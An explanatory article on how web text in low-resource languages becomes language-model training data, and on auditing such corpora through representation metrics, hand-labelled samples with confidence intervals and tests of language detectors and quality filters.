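# Bias and gaps in AI training text for low-resource languages, and how to audit them

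## How text in small languages becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns language by predicting text in an enormous collection of writing. The collection it learns from before its developers tune it to follow instructions is called its pretraining corpus. In English, that corpus can run to trillions of words on nearly every subject. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have nothing comparable, and what a model learns of them depends on what a web crawl happened to find. Depending on the language, that may be mostly scripture, machine translation, stub articles from Wikipedia or the output of a single state broadcaster. An audit measures these skews and tries to establish how they affect the finished model.

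### Many speakers, little text

A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. But Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 research papers on such languages and found little agreement on what the term means. Some authors meant a shortage of annotated examples, while others meant a shortage of software tools, linguists or native speakers. According to *In Data or Invisible* (2026), only Pratik Joshi and colleagues (2020) quantified the idea, by comparing languages on their annotated datasets and Wikipedia articles.

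*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a primer for policymakers, condensed that scheme into five levels. English is the only language at the top, Arabic is one of six on the next level, and the lowest level contains thousands of languages with 1.1 billion speakers between them. Yet *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on a dataset of 20 trillion tokens (the words or word fragments in which models process text), lists Arabic as "comparatively low-resource". The paper is comparing Arabic with Spanish, which has hundreds of billions of tokens.

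Speaker numbers are a poor guide to any of this. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, published word counts for the largest languages in their multilingual web corpus of the same name. Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, has 11.2 billion words. Danish, with about six million, has 28.1 billion. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but three times as many words as Swahili and seven times as many as Amharic. Even Latin comes out ahead of Swahili. (The unit matters too. In bytes, Hindi reaches four fifths of the Danish figure, because the standard encoding spends three bytes on a Devanagari letter and usually one on a Latin letter.)

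*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the AI models for each language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. When languages were ranked by number of models, the counts fell much more steeply after rank 116, and nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body. The study counted models rather than web text, but official status probably helps explain the amount of web text too, because schools, courts, ministries and publishers produce writing, and a language without them has to rely on individuals.

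Speakers of small languages may have little chance to write online. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in low-income countries a five-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget. In 2023, fewer than one person in twenty in these countries used basic digital services such as email or web search. People who do get online may switch languages when they type. One paper that Nigatu and colleagues reviewed describes Indigenous communities in which English and Spanish have become the dominant languages for technology and chat.

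### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a district hospital in Tanzania posts a page in Swahili on how to keep insulin cool without a refrigerator. The steps that follow are the ones Penedo and colleagues took to build FineWeb2. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that a European research consortium built using similar steps.

Before a web page can become training data, a crawler has to reach it. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a nonprofit foundation of the same name extends about once a month. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. A crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows links, so it may never find a page that few others link to. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that about a third of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses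 that no earlier crawl had visited. The foundation has asked volunteers to suggest starting points in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported in 2025 that 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses. That is a small number compared with two billion pages, but it may matter a good deal to a language with a few hundred websites.

Whether a page enters a dataset also depends on when it was crawled. FineWeb2 draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024, so it can't include a hospital page from 2025. HPLT 3.0 uses 57 snapshots that run into 2025, as well as older Internet Archive crawls.

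The archive stores the page as HTML, the code from which a browser builds the layout. Text extraction removes the menus, buttons and advertisements and keeps the main text. Both teams used a program called Trafilatura for this. If the hospital had posted its advice as a photograph of a leaflet, the advice would have been lost at this step.

The next step is language identification, in which a program called a language detector gives each page a language label and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues first set aside the documents that one detector marked as English, about 40 percent of the total, and then ran a second detector, GlotLID, which has 1,880 labels. When a detector has no label for a language, pages in that language either are lost or get labeled as another language. Detectors also make many mistakes with the languages they cover. FineWeb2 lists half a billion words of Middle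 High German, a medieval language, and most of them are presumably mislabeled.

The team then had to decide how confident was confident enough. mC4, an older corpus, kept pages only above a score of 70 percent, whatever the language. FineWeb2 has a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below the median score of its pages, within fixed limits:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

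The team chose the rule after training small models on text selected at different thresholds. The best thresholds were above 0.8 for Russian and Arabic and around 0.3 for Swahili. Even at 0.3, the filter removed almost 65 percent of the pages labeled as Swahili. A hospital page that scored 0.5, perhaps because it is full of English drug names, would stay in FineWeb2 but would be removed under a flat 70 percent rule.

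Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated documents. Most teams leave it until last because it takes so much computation, but Penedo and colleagues ran it before filtering, so that they could test one filter after another without a later step disturbing the results. Their method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of distinct five-word runs that the two have in common, the probability of a match is

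1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 77 percent when *s* is 0.75 and only 5 percent when *s* is 0.5. One document from each cluster of duplicates stays, with a note of how many there were.

The team later used that note to choose which documents to repeat during training. Its filters had removed an unusually large share both of pages with no duplicates and of pages with very many, so it proposed repeating the documents in between up to ten times. This improved the test models. It also means that a ministry announcement reprinted by five news sites may count several times as much as the hospital's page, which nobody copied.

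Filters then remove pages that look like poor text. The rules check, for instance, how often words repeat, the average word length and the share of lines that end in punctuation. Each page must also contain at least two of the language's most common words. Since word length and punctuation differ between languages, Penedo and colleagues adapted the cut-offs automatically. For two of their three groups of rules, they based the cut-offs on the language's own Wikipedia, if it had one. One method sets the limit where a tenth of the reference text would fail. Using Wikipedia as the reference makes encyclopedia prose the standard of normal writing, so a forum thread in short unpunctuated lines is more likely to fail than an article. For roughly a third of the languages, a last filter dropped documents that contained none of the words typical of the language, unless the web address pointed to that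 language.

Oepen and colleagues gave every document a quality score, discarded the lowest-scoring ones and sorted the rest into six levels, which gives developers more choice in how strictly to filter. For 104 languages, they also labelled each document by genre.

### The open corpora

The text that remains after filtering is published online for anyone to download. FineWeb2 contains 5 billion documents, or 20 terabytes of text, in 1,868 language-script pairs. A pair is one language in one script, so Serbian counts twice, once in Cyrillic and once in Latin letters. But only 203 of the pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have a hundred or fewer, very often from the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues also released the unfiltered text, so an auditor can see what the filters removed.

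HPLT 3.0 covers nearly 200 language-script pairs, about as many as FineWeb2 covers with at least 10,000 documents each. HPLT 3.0 has about 30 trillion tokens, 55 percent of them in English. Oepen and colleagues used the same tokenizer on several corpora so that they could compare them, and counted 13 trillion non-English tokens in HPLT 3.0 and 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2. MADLAD-400, a 2023 Google corpus with more than 400 languages, has 2.7 trillion non-English tokens.

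Two older corpora, OSCAR and mC4, appear repeatedly in the audits. OSCAR, from the French institute Inria and the Sorbonne, is dated 2019 in Common Crawl's list of derived datasets. mC4, from Google, includes 101 languages, selected using a detector that could identify 107. Both corpora are now mainly of historical interest, but their text is still in use. For example, *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents a new corpus for South Africa's eleven official written languages that draws on mC4 and two other web collections, CC100 and CulturaX. Any skew in those sources can pass into the new corpus unless someone checks for it.

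### Gaps in subject area, genre and viewpoint

A large, clean corpus can still lack certain subject areas, genres or viewpoints. Subject area is what a text is about, such as health, religion or law. Genre is the kind of document, such as a news report, sermon, sales page or forum post. Viewpoint is who is speaking and for whom.

A corpus can easily close one of these gaps and leave the others open. A Swahili corpus might contain thousands of pages on diabetes, all of them press releases from a health ministry. It would cover health as a subject, but it would have no questions from patients in their own words and nothing from a nurse who thinks the ministry's advice is impractical.

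Nicholas and Bhatia describe how, in 2018, users who typed "dog" some two dozen times into Google Translate and asked for a translation from Maori into English got a passage about the return of Jesus at the end of days. They attribute such output to the heavy use of the Bible in training data for languages other than English. Their criticism of Wikipedia is more about genre and viewpoint, since it contains no casual speech and very few of its editors are women.

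Genre also varies with the size of the language. Oepen and colleagues found that narrative text, especially news reports, is usually the most common genre in HPLT 3.0. In the larger European languages, persuasive text, especially product descriptions, is as common or more common. Smaller languages therefore have proportionally less sales copy, which is not obviously a problem.

### Biased compared with what

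Whether a lack of sales copy is a bias depends on what the corpus should resemble. No choice of what it should resemble is neutral, and much of the disagreement about audits is about that choice.

The most obvious thing to compare a corpus with is what speakers of the language write, but much of that is in private messages, which auditors cannot count. What speakers read is easier to estimate, at least where audience surveys or circulation figures exist, although people who read their news in a second language complicate the count. Auditors could also ask what speakers need from a model, which might be medical or legal information that hardly exists in their language yet. Nigatu and colleagues argue that too often someone other than the community defines those needs. A community may even want less data to be used. In one project they describe, speakers of Kanien'kéha, a language of North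 America, told researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died, and 3.46 of the 24 hours of recordings went into the corpus.

A high-resource corpus is the easiest reference to use, because an auditor can run the same classifier on it and on the corpus being audited. But this comparison treats the habits of the English web, including its product descriptions, as the norm. Common Crawl has a different standard. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the archive should be "representative of the open web". By that standard, a corpus with 60 percent scripture is unbiased if 60 percent of the language's web pages are scripture.

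Once there is a reference, the arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be a category's share of the corpus and *q* its share of the reference. The representation ratio is *p*/*q*, so 1 means proportional, 2 means twice the expected share and 0.5 half of it. To sum up all categories in one number, auditors can use the total variation distance:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced percentage point twice, once in a category with too much text and once in a category with too little. *D* is the fraction of the corpus that would have to change category to match the reference. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the corpus and the reference have no category in common.

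The following figures are invented. The corpus stays the same throughout and only the reference changes.

| Category | Corpus | High-resource corpus | Ratio | What speakers read | Ratio | What speakers need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 60% | 5% | 12 | 50% | 1.2 | 5% | 12 |
| News | 25% | 40% | 0.63 | 30% | 0.83 | 15% | 1.67 |
| Health | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 5% | 1 | 40% | 0.13 |
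| Other | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 15% | 0.67 | 40% | 0.25 |
| Distance *D* | | | 0.55 | | 0.10 | | 0.65 |

The absolute differences from the high-resource corpus are 55, 15, 10 and 30 percentage points. They add up to 110, and half of that gives a distance of 0.55. An auditor using this comparison would call the corpus badly skewed towards religion and short of news. The corpus is nearly proportional to what people read, and its share of health text matches exactly. It has too much news compared with what they need, and its share of health text is an eighth of what it should be.

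Whether English seems overrepresented on the web depends on the benchmark. The World Bank puts English at 45 percent of the world's web addresses, while 19 percent of people speak it, so its share of addresses is about 2.4 times its share of speakers. But English accounts for nearly 98 percent of scientific papers. Someone who wanted the web to mirror the scientific literature would get a ratio of 0.46 and conclude that the web has too little English.

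Both measures have weaknesses that are easy to overlook in a table of results. Ratios are unstable when the reference share is small. If religion made up 2 percent of the high-resource corpus instead of 5, and news took up the difference, the ratio for religion would rise from 12 to 30, while the distance would rise only from 0.55 to 0.58. The distance depends on how finely the auditor divides the categories. Merging religion and news into one category would lower it from 0.55 to 0.40, even though the corpus is the same. Two audits with different lists of subjects therefore can't be compared by their distances.

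Neither measure accounts for the amount of text. If health made up 5 percent of the reference and of both the Danish and the Amharic text in FineWeb2, both languages would score a perfect 1, even though a model would have 1.4 billion words on health to learn from in Danish and only 12 million in Amharic.

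## Reading samples of a corpus by hand

The oldest way to find out what a corpus contains is to read some of it. An auditor draws a random sample from each language, and a reader labels each line as good text or as some kind of bad text. The share of each label in the sample is an estimate of its share in the corpus. This method requires little more than a spreadsheet and time, so it works even for languages that have no classifier.

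### One hundred lines per language

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, used this method on five public datasets. Their makers had mostly judged the datasets by training a model on the text and testing it, usually in a few larger languages. Three of the datasets, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain sentence pairs meant to be translations of each other. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain running text for training language models.

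The team drew 100 random lines for each language they chose, or every line if there were fewer, for a total of 205 samples. Fifty-one volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, labelled the lines, with one person per line. An English speaker could label 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, but a volunteer sometimes needed two hours for a sample in a language they didn't know.

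A correct line could be a natural sentence of about five words or more, a shorter phrase, or boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634". The error labels were "wrong language", "not language" (product codes, garbled characters, a name on its own) and, for sentence pairs, "incorrect translation". Volunteers also flagged pornography and offensive text. The team asked them to be lenient and accept a line if most of it was in the right language, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality than to an average reader's judgment.

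Even so, 15 of the 205 samples did not contain one correct line, and 87 were less than half correct.

| Dataset | Samples | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Samples under half correct | Samples with nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
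| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |

Some of the 15 were tiny. OSCAR's entire Central Bikol corpus was a single line, which was not language. But CCAligned had 5.6 million pairs of English and Arabic written in Latin letters. In the sample of those pairs, 96 percent were not language and the rest were in the wrong language. In CCAligned's Wolof sample, 95 percent was not language.

Many of the bad translations looked convincing. In one pair, the English sentence named the prime minister of the United Kingdom and the Dutch sentence named the prime minister of the Netherlands. Reading samples also revealed errors in the data's labels. In JW300, another dataset, taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, 48 of 417 language codes belonged to sign languages. The text under those codes was mostly English or Spanish, probably because the original pages had videos with sign language interpretation.

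The labels have some connection with model quality. For 21 languages, the team compared its results with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. The rank correlation with translation quality was 0.44 for the share of correct lines, 0.66 for the amount of text, and 0.73 for the product of the two, which is roughly the number of good sentences.

For mC4, the team split pages into sentences and removed duplicates before drawing the sample. A cookie notice that appeared on a thousand pages would therefore count once in the audit, even though it would occur a thousand times in the training data of a model trained on those pages.

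### Averaging by language and by size

The table gives two averages for each dataset, and the gap between them helps to explain why nobody had reported these problems earlier. Let *c* be the share of correct lines in a language, *n* its number of sentences and *k* the number of languages. The average by language is

(1/*k*) Σ *c*

and the average by size is

Σ *n* *c* / Σ *n*

For mC4, the average share of correct sentences is 72 percent when each language counts equally and 93 percent when languages are weighted by size. Two of its languages show why the averages differ. English had 3.1 billion sentences, 93.9 percent of them correct. Luxembourgish had 2.7 million, 17.5 percent of them correct, and most of the rest was not language. The average for the pair is 56 percent with equal weights but 93.9 percent when weighted by size, because Luxembourgish lowers the English figure by less than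 a tenth of a percentage point.

Anyone who checks mC4 by drawing sentences from the whole dataset will therefore think it is in good shape. More than 63 percent of such a sample would come from the eight largest languages, all of them nearly faultless. The average by size is the right figure for someone who wants to know about a typical sentence. It is of no use to someone building a model for Shona, of which only 37 percent was correct. (Much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda.)

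The average by language depends on what counts as a language. Four of the nine mC4 samples that were less than half correct were Latin-script versions of Bulgarian, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. These categories mostly collected stray text, but each counts as much as Hausa in that average. Neither average is an estimate for the dataset as a whole, because the team didn't choose its languages at random. It took at least the ten smallest in each dataset and added those for which it had found speakers.

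### How far to trust 100 lines

A different 100 lines would have given a somewhat different result. A 95 percent confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. One way to calculate it is to consider every possible true share, rule out those that would make a sample like the observed one too unlikely, and take the rest as the interval.

Suppose 50 of 100 lines are correct. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 40 to 60 percent. If the reader finds no pornography in 100 lines, the standard error formula gives zero, which is obviously wrong. The exact calculation asks how large the true share *p* could be before a clean sample became too unlikely:

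(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

The right-hand side is 0.025 because a 95 percent confidence interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end. Solving the equation gives *p* = 3.6 percent, so a clean sample of 100 lines is compatible with a corpus in which one line in 28 is pornographic.

| Lines or documents read | Interval if half are faulty | Highest plausible share if none are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27–73% | 16.8% |
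| 50 | 36–64% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 3.6% |
| 348 | 45–55% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 0.4% |

The size of a corpus hardly affects how informative a sample is. A hundred lines are as informative about the three billion English sentences in mC4 as about its 46,000 Yoruba ones.

These intervals make some of the results less certain. Of the 44 CCAligned languages under half correct, ten, including Greek, Dutch and Turkish, scored between 42 and 49 percent, and a second sample might well put some of them above half. The other 34 scored too low for chance to explain. Rankings are less reliable. In mC4, Hausa scored 81 percent correct and Irish 77, but samples of this size are too small to show which is better.

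### Readers who do not know the language

There may be no volunteer available who speaks a small language, but Kreutzer and colleagues argue that a non-speaker can often check the sample. A non-speaker can paste a sentence into a search engine and look at the page it came from, where the web address or a headline may name the language. Text in the wrong script is easy to spot. If a sentence and its translation contain different numbers, the pair contains an error.

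The team tested the idea by having non-speakers relabel samples that proficient speakers had already labelled. On ten CCAligned languages, the two groups agreed on 79 percent of lines when choosing only between correct and incorrect. With all six labels, the paper reports average agreement of 66 percent, although the scores it lists for the ten languages average 54. On six OSCAR languages, the groups agreed 98 percent of the time using all six labels.

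The team considers this strong evidence that an auditor can do well without speaking the language. The figures are less impressive when compared with simply giving every line the same label. Only about 5 percent of the Javanese pairs were correct, so calling every pair incorrect would have matched the speaker 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the non-speaker. Across the ten languages, always choosing the more common of the two labels would have reached 67 percent, compared with 79 percent for the non-speakers. In four of the six OSCAR languages, at least 96 percent of the lines were correct, so calling every line correct would have been almost always right.

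Non-speakers therefore did better than lazy labelling, but the margin varied. For Spanish they reached 91 percent agreement, compared with a possible 58 percent by lazy labelling, and for Italian only 69 compared with 64. They can probably be relied on to notice that a corpus is mostly rubbish, but not to judge whether a plausible sentence is good Yoruba.

### Auditing before release

People who audit someone else's dataset can only warn its users, but two teams at Google read samples of their own corpora while they could still change them.

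Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, collected web text in 1,503 low-resource languages, partly to add languages to Google Translate. Nobody could read samples of all of them closely, so the team first compared the most common words in each corpus with those in text already known to be in that language. Someone then looked at the text for the 179 languages where the two lists differed too much and the corpus had more than 20,000 sentences. The Moroccan Arabic corpus had over a billion sentences, 95 percent of which mentioned casinos or gambling. The Cree corpus was almost entirely "Lorem ipsum", the dummy text designers use to fill a page.

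The team wrote filters for 62 of these languages and then audited the result, with 100 sentences in each of 72 languages. It added two labels for closely related dialects, a problem that Kreutzer and colleagues had left open, and combined the labels into one score:

score = correct + 0.5 × low quality + 0.3 × unclear dialect + 0.2 × wrong dialect

The median score was 80 out of 100, but scores ranged from 0 for Sa'idi Arabic, a dialect of Egypt, to 100. Moroccan Arabic scored 16, with 59 percent of its sentences in another language. A single score is convenient for ranking languages but can be hard to act on, because similar scores can reflect different problems. Saint Lucian Creole scored 50 because half its sentences were fine and half were in the wrong language, which a better language detector could fix. That would not help Wolof, which scored 57 because 81 percent of its text was ungrammatical,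 fragmentary or boilerplate.

In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) covered more languages but read less text in each. Two of the researchers split 498 languages, partly by which scripts they could read, and looked at 20 documents in each language. They kept a language if the text was plausibly in that language, noted any fault that a filter might remove, and marked hopeless cases for deletion.

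Because of what it found, the team dropped 79 of the corpus's 498 languages, leaving 419, and renamed or merged five whose text turned out to be in a different language. In many South and Southeast Asian scripts, a stray space had detached the sign that silences a vowel, so the team repaired the text instead of throwing it away. For Chinese, it listed strings typical of pornography and removed the pages that contained them, which cut the number of documents by 17 percent and the file size by 56 percent.

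Twenty documents is a very small sample, as the table of intervals shows, but the team was mainly deciding whether to keep a language at all. If 80 percent of a corpus is noise, the chance that fewer than half of 20 documents look noisy is below one in a thousand. At 55 percent noise, the chance is one in four, so borderline languages could easily have been either kept or dropped.

Kudugunta and colleagues deleted languages to avoid what Kreutzer and colleagues call "representation washing", in which a long list of supported languages gives a false impression of progress. Kudugunta and colleagues concede that, as non-speakers, they could not detect machine-generated or clumsy text.

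### Two readers of Czech

Oepen and colleagues used better-qualified readers and larger samples to inspect HPLT 3.0, the corpus introduced in the previous section. They had native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents each, 348 on average. The readers marked four faults: pornography, artifacts (menu items, truncated text and other page layout remnants), unnatural text and wrong language. The team published a 95 percent interval for each fault in each language, whereas earlier audits had given only percentages.

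| Language | Wrong language | Unnatural | Artifacts | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% | 3–8% | 52–62% | 0–0% |
| Asturian | 19–31% | 2–8% | 2–9% | 0–1% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% | 0–5% | 7–16% | 0–3% |
| Serbian | 0–6% | 6–27% | 48–75% | 0–6% |
| Hindi | 0–4% | 1–6% | 20–33% | 0–1% |
| English | 0–1% | 0–5% | 29–43% | 0–2% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 24–30% | 4–7% | 0–1% |

Pornography was rare, and so was text in the wrong language for most languages. The exceptions were Asturian, which contained a lot of Spanish, and Bosnian, which was mostly Serbian because the language detector had no label for Serbian in Latin script. The intervals for Serbian were wide, probably because the sample was small. English had more artifacts than Yoruba, so text in a smaller language is not always messier. But Yoruba was the only African language among the 23, because the choice of languages depended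 on which readers the team could find. Most of the nearly 200 language-script pairs in the corpus have no comparable figures.

The readers also saw only text that the pipeline had kept. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) notes the same limit in a set of hand-checked HPLT texts for testing language detectors. Those texts were heavily cleaned before anyone labelled them, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector works on the raw web.

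The two people who labelled the Czech documents disagreed widely about how much of the text was unnatural. One judged 34 percent unnatural, and the other 1 percent. The published interval of 24 to 30 percent makes Czech look like an unusually unnatural corpus, but it contains neither figure. The interval accounts for chance in which documents were sampled, so it would shrink if the two read more documents, but their disagreement would remain. Oepen and colleagues partly blame vague guidelines, but also write that naturalness is "subjective by definition". Kreutzer and colleagues had recommended adding the naturalness label.

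Even what counts as "incorrect" seems to depend on who reads the sample. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, recounts two earlier audits of WikiMatrix. Kreutzer and colleagues found 12 to 13 percent of the pairs in the English-Lombard part usable. Signoroni (2022) called half the pairs in WikiMatrix completely incorrect. Both results may be right if many translations were bad without being completely wrong, which neither figure would show on its own.

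In most of these audits, a single person read each line, so a large sample gives a precise estimate of one person's opinion. Auditors can fix this by having at least two people label some of the same lines and publishing how often they agree for each label.

### Broken text and one-sided text

All these labels describe faults in a single line or document, so they can't show that a corpus contains nothing but scripture. If a corpus consisted only of verses from the Gospel of Mark in good Zarma, a language of Niger, every line would still be a natural sentence in the right language. Zarma was one of eight languages with a perfect score in the audit by Bapna and colleagues, who warned that such scores deserve suspicion because the crawl may have found only religious text. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend verse numbers as a clue for readers who don't know the language, so a reader may use the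 fact that a line is scripture to identify its language and then mark it as correct.

A fluent machine translation also passes as correct under most of these schemes. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) looked specifically for machine translation in the Yiddish part of mC4 and found that 29.8 percent of the pages were machine-translated.

Of the audits described here, the one by Kudugunta and colleagues came closest to recording subject area. Its readers could note, for example, that a corpus was entirely Bible text. From these notes, Kudugunta and colleagues counted 141 languages with significant amounts of Bible text and 37 with material from the Jehovah's Witnesses. They didn't define "significant". They treated the notes as information for users and didn't use them to decide what to remove.

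Proper subject labels would require a fixed list of categories, a reader who understands the text, and a larger sample. Suppose health makes up 5 percent of the reference and a reader finds five health documents in a sample of 100. The confidence interval for health's share of the corpus runs from 1.6 to 11.3 percent, so the corpus could have anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 times the expected amount of health text. With 50 health documents in a sample of 1,000, this representation ratio would lie between about 0.7 and 1.3.

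A sample cannot show text that is missing from the corpus, but a speaker of the language may know that such text exists. Bapna and colleagues found almost nothing in Meetei Mayek, a script used for the Meitei language of northeastern India, and assumed that the script was archaic. Speakers told them that it was in use and was becoming the main script in the state of Manipur. Most of the Meetei Mayek text online was probably in old fonts that the language detector could not recognise.

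Viewpoint is harder to label than subject. The reader would have to record who is speaking, such as a ministry, an opposition newspaper or a patient, and what position the text takes on a particular question. Single lines are too short for this, because "The dam will benefit the region" could come from the government or from a critic quoting it. One press release in favour of the dam is not a fault, so the reader has to count documents to find a skew, such as 90 of the 100 documents about the dam coming from the ministry that is building it. People on different sides of the question would also need to label the same documents, since two Czech speakers could not even agree on which texts sounded natural.

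## Testing language detectors and quality filters

Reading a sample can show that a corpus is faulty, but often not which step of the pipeline caused the fault. If a Wolof corpus has no forum posts, the crawler may never have reached them, the language detector may have mislabeled them, or a filter may have removed them. Auditors can test the detector and the filters separately. Both make more mistakes on some languages and kinds of writing than on others.

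### Why errors swamp rare languages

Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, 10,000 of them in the target language, and a detector finds 95 percent of those, or 9,500 pages. Suppose it also wrongly accepts only 0.01 percent of the other pages, which comes to almost 100,000. The resulting corpus has about 109,500 pages, and only about 9 percent of them are in the target language.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, set out this problem and gave the general formula. Let *x* be the language's share of the crawl, *r* the share of its pages that the detector finds (its recall) and *f* the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts (its false positive rate). Precision, the share of accepted pages that really are in the language, is then

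precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Better recall would hardly help. If the hypothetical detector found all 10,000 pages, precision would still be only 9.1 percent. To reach 90 percent, the false positive rate would have to fall from one page in ten thousand to about one in a million. Confirming such a low rate would be difficult, because the detector would have to process roughly three million pages in other languages without a single false positive.

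This problem doesn't show up on ordinary test sets because they contain similar amounts of text in each language. On a test set with 1,000 pages in each of 100 languages, the same detector would wrongly accept about ten pages and have a precision of 99 percent. Caswell and colleagues saw the same gap in practice. Their detectors, trained on up to 1,629 languages, had a median F1 score of about 98 on test data (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100). They then ran a 224-language version on about 100 billion web documents and asked people who spoke the language, or a closely related one, to check samples of the output. In the median language, 5.5 percent of the sentences were in the right language.

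The mistakes followed patterns. Half of the Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The detector counted short runs of letters, and the ones in "essay" are common in Oromo. Most of the Chechen corpus was Russian written with a space after every letter. The detector also mistook English text decorated with Cherokee characters for Cherokee.

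Caswell and colleagues tried three remedies. One filter kept a sentence if at least 20 percent of its words were on a list of known words in the language. Another required at least one word that is common in the language but rare on the web overall. The third was a larger neural detector, trained partly on the noisy crawl itself. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right language.

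| Language | Unfiltered | Known words | Distinctive words | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Median | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

Word lists worked well against junk but failed for Bhojpuri and Swiss German, which each share much of their vocabulary with a much larger related language. None of the methods tested worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole.

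*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) argues that practice has changed little for most languages in 20 years, partly because researchers test detectors on text stripped of its context. The formula shows how much context could help. On a group of websites where one page in ten is in the language, the invented detector would have a precision of 99.9 percent without any improvement. But the corpus would then come only from websites that somebody already knew about.

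### CommonLID

Most test sets for language detectors contain clean, formal text. FLORES+, the most common one, contains professional translations of encyclopedia-style sentences, and another popular set uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set built from web pages instead.

The team used three detectors, each of which picked up to 1,000 documents per language from two recent Common Crawl archives, and added documents from MADLAD-400. More than eighty volunteers, many of them at online hackathons, then highlighted the parts of each document that were in their language. The team split the text into lines and removed very short lines and stray English. The resulting dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, but they are spread very unevenly, with 43,189 lines for Uzbek, 168 for Igbo and four for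 Zulu. Only 78 varieties have at least 100 lines.

The team ran eight detectors on this test set and older ones. In the table, the first two columns of scores cover only the languages a detector has a label for. In the last column, languages without a label count as zero.

| Detector | FLORES+, covered languages | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID languages covered | CommonLID, all languages |
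|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 60.4 |
| fastText (NLLB) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 49.5 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 46.4 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 34.3 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | 9.2 |

The score of GlotLID, the detector used to build FineWeb2, falls by 28 points. CLD2, a 2013 Google detector trained on web pages, loses only about nine points and scores highest on the languages it covers. But it covers 28 fewer of the tested languages than GlotLID, and the ones it leaves out probably include the hardest.

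The two test sets contain different languages, so the fall from one to the other doesn't measure only how much harder web text is. Some of the labels are also debatable. When volunteers gave a line two defensible labels, such as Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, the team kept a copy under each, so a detector that gives one answer can't get both right. One of GlotLID's listed errors is a headline about religious freedom that CommonLID labels as Uzbek and GlotLID labelled as Uyghur, though the text does look like Uyghur in Latin letters.

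The test may be too easy in another respect, because detectors chose the documents and any page that all of them missed was left out. Some volunteers at the hackathons had very little to label because the detectors had found so little in their languages.

Large language models are not an obvious solution. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a mix of all the test sets. It scored slightly below GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (92 against 94) and far below it on African languages (67 against 91). Newer models may do better, but running one on billions of pages would be expensive.

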